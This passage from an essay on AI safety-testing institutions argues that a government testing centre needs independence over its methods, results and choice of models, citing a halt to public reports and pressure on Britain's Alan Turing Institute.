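The June halt to public reports is much harder to defend on democratic grounds. An elected government can decide to ignore a finding, but voters and Congress can only judge that decision if they know roughly what the finding was. The centre's informal tie to the White House is acceptable if officials there only receive its results and ask for more tests. If they can change the results, the centre's reports will be of little use to anyone, including the president, who needs to know when a favoured company's model is dangerous.

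Formal independence does not fully protect an institute, because its funders can still put pressure on it. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, is a charity rather than part of a ministry. After the government pressed it to concentrate on defence, its head, Jean Innes, announced in September 2025 that she would step down, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025).

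A sensible division would let politicians choose the director, the budget and the broad subjects, and let the testers decide how to run tests and what the results are. A minister could still avoid bad news about a model by keeping it off the list of models to test, so the testers also need the right to choose some of the models.
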